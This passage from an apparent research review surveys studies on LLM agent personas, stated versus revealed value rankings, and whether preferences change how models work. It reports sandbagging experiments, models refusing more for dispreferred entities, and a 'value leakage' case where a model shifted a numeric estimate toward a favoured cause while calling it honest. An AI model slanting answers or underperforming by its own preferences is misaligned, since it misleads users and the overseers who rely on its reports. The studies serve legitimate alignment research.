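An agent can also be consistent by behaving similarly across different tasks. A prose persona is supposed to produce this kind of consistency, since a buyer who is careful when buying surgical gloves should also be careful when buying office chairs. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested this kind of consistency with three text games that had the same structure but different stories. The agent investigates a disease outbreak in the first, a computer fault in the second, and a theft in a Victorian mansion in the third. Each game has four stages,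 in which the agent can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around.

Each of the ten personas was described in about 80 words, for example as a careful, systematic learner who wants solid evidence, and agents got a short reminder of their persona at each stage. Three models played seven scenarios of each game three times with each persona, for 1,890 sessions in total. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents read most in the computer story, talked most in the medical one and ran the most tests in the mansion. In two of the three models, agents that talked more in the medical story did worse, and so did agents that tested more in the mansion.

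Within a single story, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But the personas' effects rarely carried over to other stories. A classifier trained to recognize the personas in one story identified them in another 10.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Coherence tests that use only one setting can miss inconsistency between settings. A persona could rank the same suppliers one way in a hospital and another way in a restaurant, and pass a transitivity test in both, even if the change of setting gave it no reason to change its ranking.

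To find out why some personas carried over from story to story better than others, the researchers measured 16 features of the agents' behaviour, such as the share of actions spent talking. They expressed each feature relative to the average for that story and calculated how well a persona's profile in one story correlated with its profile in another. An average correlation of 1 would mean that a persona stood out in the same way in every story, and 0 would mean that it had no consistent profile across stories. The most consistent persona was a sociable one that "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". The least consistent was a big-picture thinker, whose description doesn't point to any particular action.

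Wang, Lester and Srivastava call features that stand out in the same direction in every story *behavioural anchors*, and report that the number of anchors explains 65% of the variation in consistency. This result is close to circular, because they counted anchors from the same behaviour they used to measure consistency. A simple count of action words in the persona descriptions did not significantly predict which personas carried over.

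Their better evidence comes from rewriting two personas. They replaced the sociable persona's concrete words with abstract ones, so that the agent "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". In GPT-4o, its consistency fell from 0.22 to 0.01. They describe this as a 95% loss, which is accurate but makes the effect seem larger than it is, because the starting score was already low. In the main experiment, randomly shuffled persona labels produced scores above 0.33 about 5% of the time. Most of the fall came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the mansion, where the correlation dropped from 0.76 to 0.22.

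The second rewrite is more convincing. For a persona that wanted to examine every resource once, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.37, far more than chance would explain. Oddly, this persona ranked ninth of ten in the comparison with the count of action words. Since the rankings of personas differ a good deal between models, the measure may reflect one model's reading of a persona more than the persona itself.

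Both rewrites also made the prose harder to understand. "Dialogic sense-making" is more abstract than "conversation", but it is also jargon. A fairer control would be abstract and plain, such as "You like working with other people." Until someone tests that, the effect of naming an action is hard to separate from the effect of writing clearly.

If naming actions improves consistency, a benefit of wording may be mistaken for a benefit of structure. A table with weights for safety, cost and speed lists the criteria on which the suppliers differ, while a typical persona describes someone who is prudent and hates waste. An agent might choose more consistently with the table only because it doesn't have to work out what "prudent" means for a supplier. The matched design's comparison between weights and exact prose avoids this problem because both prompts name the same criteria.

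One further experiment in *The Story Shapes the Agent* bears on explicit instructions. The researchers replaced the personas with directives to spend at least 60% of actions on reading, talking or testing. The target action became more common in eight of the nine combinations of directive and story. But its share still varied between stories by 0.17 to 0.27, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 without a directive. A numerical target therefore changed what the agent did without making it behave much more alike across stories. (It may have been impossible to meet in some games, as the agent could use each source only once per stage.)

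### Rankings, examples and personality weights

An older study, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), compared two ways of giving a model a single priority. The researchers wrote 1,730 dilemmas with the help of two language models. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as truth and loyalty when a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. The researchers recorded which action a model chose, then told it to favour the other value, using either an explicit statement, such as "Truth is more important than Loyalty", or one, five or ten examples of choices that followed the priority. The table shows how often three of the 20 models switched.

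| Model | Explicit statement | One example | Best result with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 13.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 19.5% | 40.0% |

Stating the priority worked much better than illustrating it with an example. This is unsurprising, because when someone in an example chooses loyalty over truth, the reason could be loyalty, kindness or the details of the case. A prose persona falls somewhere between the two. "You would never betray a friend" is more explicit than an example, but it doesn't rank loyalty against every other value.

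The experiment measured adherence, and only on two values at a time, whereas a preference cycle needs at least three. A high rate of switching can also be a sign that a model is easily swayed. Mistral 7B had the highest rate with explicit statements, 85.4%, but it also switched in 21% of dilemmas when the researchers added a bad consequence to its preferred action and a good one to the alternative, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o. Adherence also varied with the values involved. Models followed an instruction about truth and loyalty almost perfectly, but followed one about the individual and the community only about 60% of the time.

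More recently, *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting models to adopt a Myers-Briggs personality, one of 16 types defined by four either-or dimensions. The baseline prompt contained just the type's four-letter label, such as INTP. The structured prompt left out the label and gave weights to eight underlying tendencies, with most of the weight on a dominant tendency and a smaller share on an auxiliary one. GPT-4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 then answered two personality questionnaires, and the researchers counted how many answers fitted the intended type.

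The structured version usually did better than the label. On one questionnaire, it raised accuracy on the judging–perceiving dimension by 9.75 percentage points for GPT-4 and 13.38 for Qwen, but both models scored slightly lower on the thinking–feeling dimension with the structured version than with the label. This again tests adherence, not coherence. The structured version also included guidance from Carl Jung's theory on how the tendencies work together, while the label was only four letters long. Neither version was a prose description of a person, so the result can't show whether weights work better than a well-written paragraph.

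### Agents with explicit needs or incentives

Some designers would take motivation out of the prompt and put it in the software around the model. Mikeda and Goertzel, whose proposal came up in the previous section, describe an agent that tracks needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty and caring for the user. For each need, it compares the current level with a target and treats a large gap as urgent. It then gives every possible action $a$ a score,

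$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \big(1 - D_{ik}(a)\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$, the $C$ terms are the $p_i$ considerations in the action's favour, and the $D$ terms are objections. If two considerations have values of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6. An objection of 0.5 halves that to 0.3, and an objection of 1 reduces the action's score on that goal to zero.

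Choices that follow these scores can't form a cycle while the agent's needs stay the same, but the needs are meant to change. An agent that has just comforted a distressed user may next prefer to ask a probing question, so an experimenter who pooled choices from different moments could find cycles, as with the university teacher and her meeting places. If a language model estimates how well each action serves each need, its noise and position bias will also affect the scores. The design is still untested, so how much this would matter is unknown.

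In one experiment, Su tested two real models on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used one telling the agent that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The agents succeeded on 90% of tasks with the neutral prompt and 87% with the motivational one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and allowing a second attempt after a failure, raised success to 100% with either prompt.

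This fits Su's argument that wording alone is not an incentive, but three of the four kinds of task had a 100% success rate in every condition, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could show a difference. Incentives also aren't needed to explain the improvement, since a stronger model with a second attempt would be expected to do better whether or not it responds to them.

The second set of results comes from a simulation of the full system, which includes a budget, regular reviews and permissions that the agent earns or loses. Su removed one component at a time. Without the part that matches each task to a suitable model and thinking budget, the value produced per unit of resources fell by 79%. Without the earned permissions, it fell by 48%. Removing the agent's stake in its own continuity changed it by only 0.1%. An equation in the simulation determines how the agent's effort responds to its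 incentives, so the results show which parts matter if agents respond that way, but don't test whether language models do.

Neither proposal includes a version that presents the same motive as a persona prompt. The simulation's baseline includes a fixed prompt, but the simulated agent doesn't read text, so rewording the prompt could not affect the agent. The reported results also don't include a measure of coherence. Su defines something close to one, a *stability score* that compares how often an agent takes each action on a fixed set of test questions before and after a change, such as a memory reset, but it is not among the measures listed for the simulation.

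A useful ablation would keep the model, tasks and memory the same, but replace the stored needs or incentives with a paragraph in the prompt that describes them. The paragraph would have to be updated whenever the stored values changed, because otherwise a difference between the agents could come from the outdated description. Giving both agents the same pairwise choices early and late in a long run of work would show whether storing the motive outside the prompt makes an agent's choices more coherent.

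## Whether stated value rankings predict choices in concrete cases

Asking an agent how it ranks privacy against honesty helps a designer predict how it will trade one against the other only if the ranking it states in the abstract resembles the one its choices imply. Researchers check this by collecting both rankings and correlating them.

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose a model ranks four values in reply to abstract questions, and a researcher infers a second ranking from its choices in dilemmas.

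| Value | Stated rank | Rank from choices | Difference squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Care | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Creativity | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 | 9 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. With $n$ values, no ties and a difference of $d$ between the two ranks of each value, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{4 \times 15} = -0.2.$$

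The correlation is negative even though truthfulness, care and creativity come in the same order both times. In a list of four, moving one value from last to first is enough to make the correlation negative. Longer lists are less sensitive to a single value, but chance still affects the result. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values will have a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time.

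### LitmusValues

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test that later studies have reused. Its 16 values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models. To get a model's stated ranking, the researchers ask it 1,200 questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold. The questions cover every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings.

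To get a revealed ranking, the researchers give the model 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI is overstating the results of an experimental medicine, and that sick children will die without it. Reporting the truth supports truthfulness, while helping with the lie supports collaboration and protection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values behind it. If the model reports the truth, the researchers count a win for truthfulness over the other two values, then convert the wins into Elo scores.

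Chiu and colleagues compared stated and revealed value rankings for only two models, GPT-4o (correlation −0.115) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.318). Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing. That jump alone can't explain the low correlations, because moving one value from 14th to first and leaving the others in order would still give a correlation of 0.73. Both correlations are negative but well within the range expected for unrelated rankings, so they don't show that the models choose against their stated values.

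The value labels are a weak point. Human annotators mostly agreed that the labeled values supported the actions, but several values often support the same action, and only one of them may have influenced the model's choice. A value can rank low just because it often appears beside one that the model rejects. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) criticizes earlier analyses for treating all the values that support a chosen action as equally preferred.

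The revealed ranking does seem to carry some information about how models behave. Across 28 models, a higher score for privacy correlated with safer results on HarmBench, a test of whether models assist with harmful requests ($\rho = 0.51$), and a higher score for care correlated with less safe results ($\rho = -0.48$). The correlation was significant for six of the 16 values, compared with about one expected by chance.

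### A general principle and a particular case

For each principle, *Alignment Revisited* compares how often a model endorses it with how often the model follows it in concrete scenarios. The researchers wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other topics, asked ten paraphrases of each, and paired each question with several scenarios. A model that endorses a principle in 90% of paraphrases and follows it in 50% of scenarios has a deviation of 0.4.

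The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity (0.617) and least on fairness (0.203). The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, despite instructions to choose.

The paper also reports the KL divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. It was larger for GPT-4.1 (0.697) than for Gemini (0.424), which the paper interprets as a sign that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more. But the divergence was calculated from the same answers, so it gives no further evidence about that reasoning. It also exaggerates shifts that start near certainty. For example, a fall from 99% to 59% counts more than twice as much as a fall from 90% to 50%. One Gemini entry lists a deviation of 0.312 with a divergence of zero, which is impossible.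 For these reasons, the plain deviations are safer to use.

Some deviations from a model's stated values look reasonable. GPT-4.1 answered that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a driverless car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. The researchers count the second choice as a deviation from utilitarianism, but the model's first answer covered sacrificing only one person, and a second death is an obvious reason to answer differently.

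In other items, the general question and the scenario cover different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is about people rather than the model's own principles. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who is attractive and earns \$80,000, and must say which of two women he likes. Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, objects to casting a model as a person. She also objects to treating a model's forced choice between "she" and "he" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias. The prompt allows no neutral pronoun, so the model has no good way to avoid stereotypes.

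In the Peter scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner. When Peter was replaced with Kate, whose looks and income were the same as his, it chose the richer one. Asked to justify the choice, it cited compatibility and did not mention gender.

### When models may decline to rank

Claude's neutral answers raise the possibility that part of the gap comes from forcing models to choose. *Mind the Gap* tested this on 24 models, using the values and dilemmas from LitmusValues and varying whether a model could also answer "Equal" or "Depends".

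| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row may come from allowing neutral answers and discarding them, which would keep many arbitrary choices out of the stated ranking. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case, and an abstract question doesn't describe one. A model that has to pick a value may rely on something irrelevant, such as which word sounds nobler, and asking in both orders doesn't remove that bias. When neutral answers were available, models used them for 48.2% to 100% of the abstract questions.

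Part of the improvement could also come from the wording. The new abstract questions describe the two values as conflicting, as they do in the dilemmas, while the original LitmusValues questions don't mention a conflict. If the forced version kept the original wording, the two abstract tests differed in wording as well as in answer options.

Discarding neutral answers is a much bigger problem in the dilemmas, because some models gave a neutral answer to nearly all of them. If a model takes a side in only 2% of 3,000 dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values is based on just 60 choices. That ranking is mostly noise, so its correlation with any other ranking will be near zero. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just under that limit still makes too few choices to rank its values reliably.

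Discarding neutral answers can also distort a ranking that has plenty of data. Suppose a model prefers creativity to one of the 15 other values and is neutral between creativity and the remaining 14. Creativity then wins 100% of its decisive comparisons. If care beats 12 values and loses to three, it wins only 80% and ranks below creativity. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would give creativity 53% and rank care above it, but would treat "Depends" as if it meant "Equal".

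Reports of the 0.7 correlation should therefore include the share of questions a model answered decisively. If a model ranks values reliably in a fifth of comparisons and answers "Depends" to the rest, a designer learns little about most of the trade-offs.

Neutral options sometimes have a smaller effect. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a "Skip" option rarely changed the pattern of definite answers by more than five percentage points.

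### Putting the ranking in the prompt

If a model's choices don't follow its stated ranking, a designer could try putting the ranking in the prompt. *Mind the Gap* did this with each model's own ranking from the questions that allowed neutral answers. The system prompt listed all 16 values in strict order, with definitions. It included instructions to identify the values behind each action and choose the action supported by the highest-ranked one.

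Prompting models with a structured motivation did not reliably bring their choices closer to their stated value rankings. Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B improved modestly, but many models' choices matched their rankings less well than before, and the Claude models consistently got worse. The length of the value list may be part of the problem. The researchers cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which a similar prompt improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

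Models handle a single value much better. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave four models a value and asked which of four actions best reflected it. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did somewhat worse when told to act as a person who holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance fell the most, by 3.9% on average and at most 6.6% for any one value. This slightly favours explicit instructions over personas, though the test measures how well models adhere to a given value rather than how coherent their choices are.

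The test in *Mind the Gap* may also underestimate how well models followed the list. Suppose creativity is last on the list but usually supports the same action as privacy, which is first. A model that follows the list perfectly will choose that action nearly every time, so creativity will get a high Elo score. Researchers could apply the list to the 3,000 labelled dilemmas to find the highest correlation that such a model could reach.

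### Intentions about a specific behaviour

Stated values might also predict choices poorly because they are so general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared general and specific self-reports in 11 models. The general questionnaire measured the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The specific one followed the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an act from a person's intention to do it. The theory traces that intention to their attitude towards the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

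The models did four tasks. In a card game, they decided how many cards to turn over, risking a penalty. In a sycophancy test, they answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree and answered again. In an honesty test, they rated their confidence in factual answers and then rated it again on review. The last task measured implicit bias through word associations.

Each model did each task under 54 conditions, which combined 27 settings of temperature, random seed and system prompt with two versions of the questionnaire. The two versions described opposite policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring when unsure. The correlations are across runs of the same model, so they show whether a model behaves differently in the runs where it reports a different intention or attitude. The table gives the average correlation for the specific questionnaire, using attitude for the honesty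 task and intention for the others.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Specific questions predicted more than Big Five traits did. In the same conversation, the first three tasks averaged 0.40, close to the human figure, while the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks.

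But the questionnaire may have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The models' self-reports of sycophancy were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in the two settings was uncorrelated (−0.02). Models that had just read about a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. A designer who questions an agent at the start of a conversation may therefore also be instructing it. When the questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across all the tasks.

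The negative result for implicit bias is harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation, because it reverses the sign of the behaviour depending on which policy the questionnaire described. Suppose a model always rates the unbiased policy 5 and the fast, intuitive policy 2, and always shows a bias of 0.5. Its behaviour is scored as −0.5 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second, so the correlation is −1. The model's behaviour conflicts with the policy it endorses, but a stronger intention to be fair hasn't made it more biased.

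A prose persona can make an agent describe itself more consistently without making it act accordingly. When 30 character descriptions replaced the varied settings, self-reports became more stable across conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But no model that had lost the correlation between self-report and behaviour regained it, and for honesty the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Models' self-descriptions match their behaviour poorly even when the questions are written specifically for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models about habits such as refusing too readily and adding unwanted disclaimers. Their answers were very consistent over 30 repetitions, but had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of the models' behaviour. On caution, where the human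 ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14.

### Knowledge of itself, or of AI in general

Even a high correlation between stated rankings and choices does not necessarily mean that a model knows its own values. If all models choose alike, any model's stated ranking will predict every other model's choices about as well as its own. Huang and colleagues had ten models choose between actions representing ten values in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit, and the value profiles of every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99. The link between a standard values questionnaire and these choices was weak, at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so a gap between the two is not unique to AI.

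Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the self-knowledge of 12 models. They measured the models' behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when a user pushes back, and then asked the models to predict these rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they also saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.

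The average of other models' self-reports fitted a model's behaviour even better, at 0.35, but averaging gives that method an advantage because it removes noise. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers singly, they fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted the behaviour of other models. A lack of differences between models doesn't explain this small gap, since in some tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model. Models did clearly report less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

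The same check would be easy to run on value rankings. With 24 models, there are 24 correlations between a model's stated ranking and its own choices, and 552 between a model's stated ranking and another model's choices. If the first group is no higher on average than the second, the stated rankings reflect what AI models tend to value, not anything specific to the model that gave them. A designer could still use them to help predict an agent's choices, but not to decide between two agents. They would also fail to identify an agent with unusual values, when a warning would be most useful.

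### Two sets of words

In a LitmusValues dilemma, the model still only reads about a situation and names an action, so the correlation compares two verbal tasks. The answers could agree because the model recognizes which value each question tests and gives the respectable answer both times. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, warns that explicit wording can have this effect.

Two verbal tasks can also yield different value preferences for the same model. Nair and Wang had small models from five families choose an action in everyday dilemmas, and separately write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with the values they preferred most. The values the models favored in their short choices correlated only weakly with the order of values in their long answers. Further training to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match only modestly. The ranking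 also varied with the number of arguments, especially between five-argument answers and longer ones.

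## Whether choices between outcomes predict how an agent works

Suppose a language model always picks "60 giant pandas are saved" over "one cockroach is saved". Later, a user asks it for an essay and mentions that a good one will win money for pandas. If the preference for saving pandas also guides how the model works, this essay should be better than one it writes to win money for the cockroach. The two essays should be equally good if the preference only describes how the model answers questions about outcomes.

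Some experiments go part of the way from choosing to acting. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, where models have to do the task they pick, Wang and colleagues offer a shorter and a longer version of a tedious task. They fit the probability that a model picks the shorter one as

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_2 T)}},$$

where $T$ is the average length of the shorter task in tokens. If $b$ is 0.5, each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of picking the shorter task by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The choice now has a consequence, but the model still knows that it is choosing. A stricter test gives the model a task, changes who or what benefits from it, and measures the work.

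### Why a ranking need not motivate

An agent can have a perfectly coherent ranking of prizes and work equally hard for all of them. Suppose extra care raises its chance of winning a prize by $\Delta p$ and costs it $c$. The care is worth taking if

$$\Delta p\,(h + u) > c,$$

where $u$ is the utility of the prize and $h$ is the value the agent puts on success whatever the prize.

Suppose ordinary care adds 0.2 to the chance of winning and has a disutility of 1, and exceptional care adds another 0.1 to the chance and another 2 to the disutility. The agent then takes ordinary care when $h + u$ is above 5, and exceptional care when it is above 20. If $h$ is 10, the agent takes ordinary care for prizes worth 1 and 5, although it would always choose the second over the first. It takes no care over a prize worth −8. An instruction that raised $h$ to 25 would lead the agent to take exceptional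 care for either of the good prizes.

People's preferences between outcomes may not predict how carefully they work. A surgeon may much prefer saving a friend to saving a stranger and still operate on both with the same care. An agent's choices may also fail to predict its work because it doubts that the prize is real, or because its preferences affect its answers only when a question asks it to compare outcomes.

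### Donation advice and quiz answers

*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability. Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model's preferences affect its behaviour without anyone telling it to act on them. Sandbagging may require such an effect, though they did not measure sandbagging directly.

The experiment used five models from two developers, all unnamed, and 72 entities to which a person might donate. The models chose between the entities in every possible pair, and separately ranked 36 of them in a single answer. For every model, the ranking derived from the paired choices had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the direct ranking. As a check, the models also put the entities in alphabetical order. They did this almost perfectly, and the resulting order was unrelated to their preferences.

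The models then advised a user who had won \$1,000 in a lottery on which of two entities should get the money. Their advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with their pairwise preferences. This is higher than the correlation between the two preference rankings, though the comparison is rough because one figure covers 72 entities and the other 36. The donation question may therefore have mostly repeated the preference question. The preference prompt asked which entity has the most positive impact on the world, and a donor would want to know much the same thing.

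Refusals are better evidence that preferences affect behaviour, because the models were not asked to refuse. All five models refused to give donation advice more often for entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing. They described the donation as a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals for the most preferred quarter of entities, compared with 51–61% for the least preferred quarter.

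The effect on work was much weaker. A user asked for help with a true-or-false question from BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, and said that a correct answer would win \$1,000 for a named entity. Over 9,427 questions, accuracy rose with the model's preference for the entity in Model B (correlation 0.55) and Model C (0.64). It fell in Model D (−0.24), though this result became significant only on a second set of questions. The other two models showed no clear trend.

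The effect is smaller than these correlations suggest. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. If accuracy rose by 0.01 percentage points with each step up the ranking, the correlation would be 1, but the total gain over 72 entities would be only 0.71 points.

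Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools: 53 from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Each model attempted every task five times on behalf of each of its five most and five least preferred entities. No model did detectably better for the entities it preferred.

The researchers warn that this test could have missed a small effect. It gave each model 1,325 GAIA runs for preferred entities and as many for the others. If a model succeeded 80% of the time and the runs were independent, the smallest difference with a four-in-five chance of detection would be

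$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{1325}} \approx 0.043,$$

or about 4 percentage points. For Cybench, with 400 runs on each side, it would be about 8 points. An effect the size of Model C's on BoolQ would almost certainly go unnoticed.

As one explanation, Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful strongly pushes them to do well no matter who benefits. In the simple model above, this would mean a large $h$.

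### Writing for a preferred prize

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a more direct test, using writing tasks on which performance can vary by degree. Zhou and Ackerman started from the utility functions mentioned earlier, which predicted held-out choices well for all seven models. Three of the four domains these functions covered were about lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The fourth was political policies.

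Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models compared the two resulting texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes at stake.

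Some of the prizes were very different in size. In the religion domain, DeepSeek V3.2's three highest-ranked outcomes each saved 1,000 people, while its three lowest-ranked each saved one. Yet across 8,400 pairs of texts, the text written for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred prize.

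| Comparison | Wins for the first condition | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred prize against a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Exhortation against no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

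The writing did not improve when the researchers replaced the original prize, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, with one the model preferred and left out the exhortation. This could have meant that the models were already writing as well as they could, or that the judges could not recognize better writing. The exhortation, which told the model that the task was extremely important and to use all the care it could, rules out both explanations, because adding it while keeping the hospital project as the prize improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations.

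When the competition funded something harmful, such as research into biological weapons aimed at an ethnic group, the models that didn't refuse wrote worse than when there was no prize. The sentence about the prize could therefore affect the quality of their work, which suggests the models weren't simply ignoring it.

Measurements of the texts match the judges' assessments. The exhortation added an average of 17 words to an essay and 66 to an incident report, while a preferred prize added 0.3 and 1.6 words respectively. Under the exhortation, 88% of the 59 features the researchers tracked moved in the direction the judges favoured, compared with 52.5% under the preferred prize.

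*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, shows how easily a test of this kind can fail. The researchers first tried a similar exhortation on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, and scores did not improve. Models seem to do their best on such tests by default, so a preferred prize could hardly have raised their scores. BoolQ may have the same problem, although Models B and C had some room to improve, since they answered slightly better when the prompt named an entity than under either control prompt.

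### What the null result leaves open

A small effect is still possible. The upper limit of the interval for the main comparison is 53.6%, or about 51.7% if each tie counts as half a win, since the judges declared a tie in 54% of pairs. A small effect is most likely in grant abstracts. The preferred side won 53.8% of those comparisons and its abstracts were about five words longer, but neither difference is convincing after allowing for the number of comparisons.

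The work also did not improve steadily as the gap in utility widened. Only the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps stands out, with 57.3% of wins going to work done for the preferred prize. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this entirely to the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. Several models' lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. The models may have responded to these as they did to the harmful prizes. If so, their rankings would predict the quality of their work here, but only for the lowest-ranked policies.

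The experiment also found no prize that made any model work harder. The exhortation and the "world-class" role are instructions about how to write, and the harmful prizes may trigger a trained reluctance to assist with harm. All the results fit an agent with a high $h$, which does ordinary work for any acceptable prize, worse work for a repugnant one, and better work when told to. Such an agent could still prefer some prizes to others, but too weakly to change how it works.

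A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The post's author replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and did change the work, and that the models' reasoning suggested they believed the competition was real much more often than it suggested they doubted it. The second point is stronger, because a model trained to avoid harmful projects might write worse even for one it considers fictional. Turning on reasoning did not produce an effect in the essay task either.

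Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences inferred from pairwise choices do not act as incentives. This is a fair reading for the models, tasks and prizes they tested, but the tasks were short and the models were not the most capable available. The results also don't show that these models lack motivating preferences altogether.

### Biased estimates and repeated attempts

Other experiments have found that what a model likes can affect its answers and actions. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is named for cases where a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will get a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and a bad cause will get one if it falls on the other.

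Most of the models shifted their estimates in the direction that would help the good cause. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would help, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, and kept describing the figure as honest in its reasoning. Shifting an estimate takes no extra effort, since the model only has to write a different number.

In another test, models picked one of two leisure activities for a group of friends who had asked for a completely random choice. GPT-5.5 more often picked activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between rating and selection rate. Giving it a tool that returned the current time, which it could have used as a source of randomness, reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often saw the time before deciding which activity it would select. A coin-flip tool reduced the correlation to 0.14.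 Two Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the user rather than what the model itself prefers, and Betley and colleagues could not fully separate the two.

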